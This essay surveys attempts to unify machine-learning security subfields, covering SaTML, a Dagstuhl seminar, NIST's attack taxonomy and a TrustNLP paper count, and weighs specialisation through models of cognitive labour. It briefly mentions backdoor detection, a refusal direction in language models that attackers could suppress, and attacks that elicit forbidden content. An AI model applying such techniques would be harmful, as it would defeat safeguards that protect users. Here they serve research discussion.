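### A conference, a seminar and a taxonomy

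Other efforts have tried to bring researchers together without first agreeing on a theory. The most direct is the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which first met in February 2023. Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, two of the researchers who had diagnosed the fragmentation in 2016, headed the programme committee. The call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2022), lists "developing a unified, coherent scientific community" among the conference's aims.

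The call for papers covered all four subfields: attacks and defences, verification of system properties, privacy, and interpretability. It also included papers that organise existing knowledge, which may be harder to publish at conferences that prioritise new results. The topic list for the *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, held in Munich in March 2026, still includes all four subfields.

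SaTML's list of topics shows only which submissions its organisers hoped to receive. The best sign that SaTML has connected subfields is its 2024 competition, which tested interpretability tools on planted backdoors. There appears to be no published count of how often SaTML papers on one subfield cite work from another, or how often their authors had previously published separately. FAccT's experience suggests caution, since its members valued exposure to other disciplines but were less sure that mixing them had improved peer review.

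In July 2022 a smaller group met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The organisers' report, *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues), states that no comprehensive theory or design method for secure machine learning is known. The seminar brought together people from both sides of the dispute over who discovered adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and Pavel Laskov had worked on malware and spam, and Nicholas Carlini was known for breaking defences of deep networks.

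Explainability was one of the seminar's four themes, along with attacks, defences and theoretical foundations. Konrad Rieck warned in a talk on explainability that different methods can explain the same prediction in conflicting ways, and that some give sensible-looking results even for random models. An attacker might also manipulate the explanation along with the prediction, so that the user "may be fooled twice". Rieck combined a lesson from interpretability with a threat from security, but ended with open problems.

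The participants also discussed a cause of separation that a shared theory wouldn't remove. Giovanni Apruzzese described a paper that security conferences rejected four times before another venue accepted it. Each time, reviewers complained that details of its datasets were missing, although they were in an appendix. Apruzzese suspects that reviewers are more critical of experiments on unfamiliar data, while papers using familiar benchmarks can leave out the same details. This is one researcher's experience, but similar reviewing habits would make work that crosses subfields harder to publish. A working group said that researchers and practitioners mostly work independently, and advised them to cooperate more closely.

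NIST's taxonomy of attacks is meant to provide a common vocabulary, which is easier to achieve than a common theory. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. For models that make predictions, the goals are to disrupt the system, corrupt its outputs or extract private information. This is close to the scheme Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, such as getting a model to produce content its developer has forbidden.

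Standard names help engineers, regulators and researchers know when they are discussing the same attack. The taxonomy also covers privacy attacks and evasion in one document. But it is about attacks, so it covers formal verification mainly as a possible defence, and it gives no rule for predicting whether two defences will conflict. Nobody has to adopt the names, so other work can still use different ones.

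### A test from language processing

If these efforts had unified the field, recent papers should show it. A partial test comes from TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language processing that began in 2021. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, reviewed all 144 papers in its published proceedings. They sorted the papers into six topics, and a paper could belong to more than one:

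| Topic | Papers, 2021–2025 | Papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 25 | 13 |
| Fairness and bias | 24 | 6 |
| Explainability | 16 | 13 |
| Robustness and attacks | 19 | 8 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 11 | 9 |
| Privacy | 8 | 1 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the workshop still has no framework connecting its concerns. Existing benchmarks for language models list the aspects of trustworthiness without formalising how they interact. New kinds of model have driven the research instead. For example, after the first widely used chat models appeared in late 2022, the 2023 workshop had six papers each on robustness, privacy and truthfulness, while the previous two years had produced only one paper in total on those topics. Gupta and colleagues fear that each new ability will start "yet another disconnected line of trust research".

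The reviewers' counts allow a rough check of that conclusion. The workshop published 103 papers from 2021 to 2025, and the reviewers gave them 103 topic labels in total. In 2026 it published 41 papers, which received 50 labels. Papers that combined topics therefore seem to have been rare until 2026, when they became somewhat more common. For two topics in 2026, the review's text gives slightly lower figures than its table. Using the lower figures would reduce the 50 labels to 47, but the number of labels per paper would still have risen.

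The labels probably understate how much the topics mix, because the reviewers asked which aspect of trustworthiness each paper mainly addressed. Labelling also took some judgement, since one author and two language models agreed completely on only 60% of the papers, and the author decided the rest. Gupta and colleagues found a similar mix of topics in about 2,000 papers from larger language-processing conferences, so the workshop does not seem unusual for its field. However, it cannot represent cryptography or formal methods, and verification was not among the topics.

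Several papers at the workshop studied more than one goal, especially from 2024 onwards. One found that making a language model fairer did not reliably make it easier to explain, or vice versa. Another found that a way of adapting a model to a task with less computing power preserved the model's accuracy but sometimes made it less fair. Papers like these document trade-offs in particular models but don't offer a theory that would predict them.

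Interpretability produced the strongest movement between subfields. Papers on explainability rose from two in 2025 to 13 in 2026, largely because researchers had begun to examine and alter the internal activity of language models. Some of this work directly concerns safety. One group showed that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests corresponds to a direction in its internal activity, which an attacker could suppress and a defender could strengthen. Another proved that testing only a model's outputs cannot guarantee that it will still behave well after another training update. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators examine a model's internal activity as well as its outputs when testing any aspect of trustworthiness.

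## When is specialisation worth its costs?

Unifying the subfields would take time that researchers could spend on their own subjects. A privacy researcher who spends a year learning formal verification will prove fewer theorems about privacy. Whether unifying them is worthwhile depends on what the subfields gain from being separate, and on how much of that gain they would keep if their researchers read more of one another's work.

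### Narrow definitions

Differential privacy is the best example of what a specialised subfield can achieve. Since 2006 its researchers have worked from one definition and close variants of it, which limit how much one person's record can affect the probability of any result. These limits combine simply. Suppose a hospital publishes two statistics from the same records, one with ε = 0.5 and one with ε = 0.3. One patient's record can multiply the probability of any pair of results by at most e^0.5 × e^0.3 = e^0.8, so the total ε is 0.8. Researchers could therefore build private procedures out of smaller private steps, and DP-SGD is a long series of such steps. The 2020 US Census release applied the definition at large scale.

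A fixed definition also lets new results improve old ones. Abadi and colleagues proved a tighter bound on how much DP-SGD leaks. The bound changed only the accounting, so anyone who had already trained a network with DP-SGD got a stronger guarantee without retraining it.

Interpretability has nothing comparable. Its researchers disagree about basic terms, so two teams can study the same neuron and reach different conclusions about whether anyone understands it. The field also has no rule for combining explanations of a network's parts into a measure of how well people understand the whole. Gross and colleagues' proofs about toy transformers come closest, but in that work the small unexplained errors compounded.

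A narrow definition has a drawback, since people may overlook the risks it leaves out. A small ε does not stop a clinic from editing laboratory values, and the vendor of a private model may not think to check. Robustness research has had a similar problem. Image researchers agreed to measure an attack by how far it changes the pixels, and their certificates improved steadily. But real attackers also crop and blur images, which can change the pixels by much more than those certificates cover.

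These benefits come from having a precise definition, and researchers can have one without ignoring other subfields. Precise definitions even make it easier for subfields to borrow ideas from one another. Lecuyer and colleagues could apply differential privacy to pixels because its definition specifies exactly what may change and what must stay nearly the same.

### Dividing researchers between methods

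Another argument for specialisation is that separate groups try more approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gave this argument a mathematical form. Suppose 20 researchers want a reliable way to find backdoors in networks. They can search for triggers by trial and error or study the network's internal activity. If n researchers work on a method, its chance of success is

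$$p\,(1-e^{-kn})$$

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited researchers, and k is how quickly adding researchers raises the chance of success. Suppose p is 50% for trigger search and 30% for internal activity, and k is 0.2 for both. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

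Trigger search is the better method, but the twentieth person to join it would add only 0.2 percentage points to its chance of success. The first person to study internal activity would add 5.4 points. The best division is the one at which another researcher would add equally to either method. If N is the total number of researchers, the number who should work on the better method is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

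This gives 11.3, or 11 people in practice:

| Trigger search | Internal activity | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49.1% |
| 14 | 6 | 67.9% |
| 11 | 9 | 69.5% |
| 0 | 20 | 29.5% |

If every researcher chose the more promising method, all 20 would search for triggers. Kitcher points out that ambition can help. Suppose there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all 20 searching for triggers, each would have about a 2.5% chance of winning, while someone who switched to the other method alone would have a 5.4% chance. People would keep switching until the division was 14 to 6, which is almost as good as the best possible division.

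Dividing the work is not always right. With only four researchers and a p of 20% for internal activity, all four should search for triggers. The model also assumes that researchers can judge each method's chances, which Kitcher calls an idealisation. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a later research summary with nearly the same title, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's model and a similar model changes their behaviour qualitatively.

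The larger difficulty is that Kitcher's researchers use rival methods to reach the same goal, while privacy and verification are different goals. Kitcher treats how to divide researchers among whole fields as a separate problem, which the model does not solve. The argument does apply to shared problems such as finding backdoors, but even there it does not justify the two groups ignoring each other. The prize-seekers divide themselves well only because they know how many people are working on each method and can switch methods. Separate training makes switching harder, a practical problem that *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* also raises.

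### Can researchers share too much?

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman found a possible reason for groups to know less about one another's results. In his example, four medical researchers are choosing between an established treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each tests the treatment they prefer. Everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, so only the two who prefer the new one produce useful evidence.

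Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests go against it, which has a 16% chance of happening in Zollman's example. If all four researchers share their results, even the most optimistic one's confidence falls from 66% to 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If that researcher had seen only their own result, their confidence would have fallen to 56%, and they would have tested it again.

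Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, the group reached the right answer more often than when everyone saw all the results, but it took longer. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had so few connections that removing any connection would have split the group in two.

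This effect depends heavily on the treatments' success rates and the size of the group. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was right 100% of the time and took 1,977.

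The result was also fragile in later simulations. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated a community on a changing network based on a dataset of real contacts, and the community reached the correct consensus. The wrong consensus occurred only in isolated cases, on harder problems in a fully connected comparison network. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compared three kinds of communication under the same conditions. Groups that shared evidence or averaged their beliefs generally did better than groups that did not communicate, but exchanging bare yes-or-no opinions usually made groups less accurate. However, Assaad's simulated researchers receive new evidence whatever they believe, so they cannot abandon a good option as Zollman's do.

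Zollman's own review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), accepts that a variety of approaches helps little on easy problems. It also cites laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes solved problems better when their members could see less of one another's work.

The model would justify separation in machine learning security only if the subfields were choosing between the same options, the evidence were weak enough to mislead them, and researchers stopped testing an option once they lost faith in it. The subfields would also have to share their results eventually, because Zollman's sparse networks are still connected, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* attributes the benefit to variety that lasts only until the group reaches a consensus.

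Some questions may meet these conditions, such as whether superposition causes adversarial examples. The evidence on this is indirect and varies with the network, so it could help if some groups kept testing explanations that others had given up. Lessons about how to test defences do not meet them. An attack that reduces a defence's accuracy to zero leaves little room for doubt, so researchers gain nothing from hearing about it late. Even for hard questions, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than withholding results, such as demanding more data before accepting a theory or encouraging some people to keep testing the less promising one.

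### When rediscovery is useful

Separate groups sometimes discover the same thing, which can make the finding more credible. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One supporting experiment raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. But if the second team reused the first team's data and code, it would have got the same result whether or not the claim was true, and the probability should stay at 80%.

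Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, looked for this effect in biomedicine. They compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of automated experiments. Claims with low support, typically from a single paper, agreed with the experiments 19% more often than chance would predict, while claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, agreed 45.5% more often.

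Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 claims that had support from several papers. The odds that the experiments would confirm a claim were about six times as high when its supporting papers had the least overlap in authors as when they had the most, and the ratio was similar for overlap in methods. This does not prove that independence made the claims more reliable, because independent teams may be more interested in effects that are easy to reproduce. They also found that two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% if they did not, so agreement within a close community is weaker evidence than it looks.

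Biggio's and Szegedy's groups both discovered gradient-based attacks, and the duplication was probably useful as confirmation. One group started from malware detectors and the other from image networks, so a peculiarity of malware data could not explain both results. The later work on probing was mostly wasted effort, because mechanistic researchers learned little from it that they could not have read in earlier work on language models.

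A second proof of a theorem adds little certainty unless people doubted the first, but it may lead to further results. Two groups independently turned robust estimators into private ones, and each went on to prove things that the other had not.

Separate subfields may produce independent evidence for the same finding. But if they publish it under different names, people who read only one subfield's papers see a single result, so someone who reads both has to connect the two.

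### Umbrella terms

A common label does not by itself connect subfields, a complaint Gupta and colleagues make about trustworthy language processing. Labels can also spread for reasons unrelated to the research, and "trustworthy AI" could attract students and grants as "mechanistic" has. An umbrella term is still useful to buyers. A hospital, for example, needs one model that is private, accurate and hard to fool, whether or not a single theory covers all three. But a vendor who calls a model trustworthy should have to say which of these properties have been tested.

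### When to build a bridge

Connecting two subfields is most clearly worthwhile when a theorem from one solves a problem in the other. A shared word doesn't show that this is possible. Researchers need to write down what may change in each problem, what must stay nearly the same, and where that limit must hold. Private and robust estimation are close on all three points. Making the connection may take only a few people a short time, since randomised smoothing soon stopped depending on the privacy theory it came from.

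A shared method of evaluation needs wider and longer contact, because people can keep using a poor test for years if their reviewers use it too. *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities* (Smaldino and O'Connor, 2022) gives an example from sports science. Many sports scientists used a statistical method called magnitude-based inference, which often finds effects that do not exist. Statisticians criticised it from 2008 onwards, but sports scientists kept approving one another's papers. When the method's inventors submitted a defence of it to a leading journal, reviewers from statistics rejected the paper, and the journal later banned the method. The inventors published their defence in another journal, where sports scientists reviewed it.

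Smaldino and O'Connor also simulated two communities of 100 researchers. In one, 95% used the worse of two methods. This community would not have changed on its own, because its reviewers either favoured their own method or could not tell which was better. The better method could take over if some reviewers came from the other community, where it was already common, or if researchers sometimes copied that community's methods. Copying had the larger effect. Contact can occasionally spread the worse method instead, for example when neither community can judge quality and only the one with the worse method insists on its own, or when the worse method lets people publish much faster.

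Adaptive attacks are a good candidate for this kind of exchange, since robustness researchers learned to use them years before many privacy researchers did. But reviewers from another subfield may not be enough. Smaldino and O'Connor note that their model does not cover practices that authors leave out of their papers, such as reporting only favourable results. Reviewers can read which attack a defence's developers used, but they cannot easily tell how hard the developers tried to make it work. Letting outside specialists attack the defence would be a better test.

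Engineers also need research that connects subfields when two defences have to run in the same system, since one can undo the other even if they share no theory. Testing every combination would take a lot of work. Ten defences make 45 pairs, or 90 if the order matters, and each pair may behave differently on another model or dataset. Developers can start with the pairs that somebody plans to deploy, and test the finished model for every risk those defences target.
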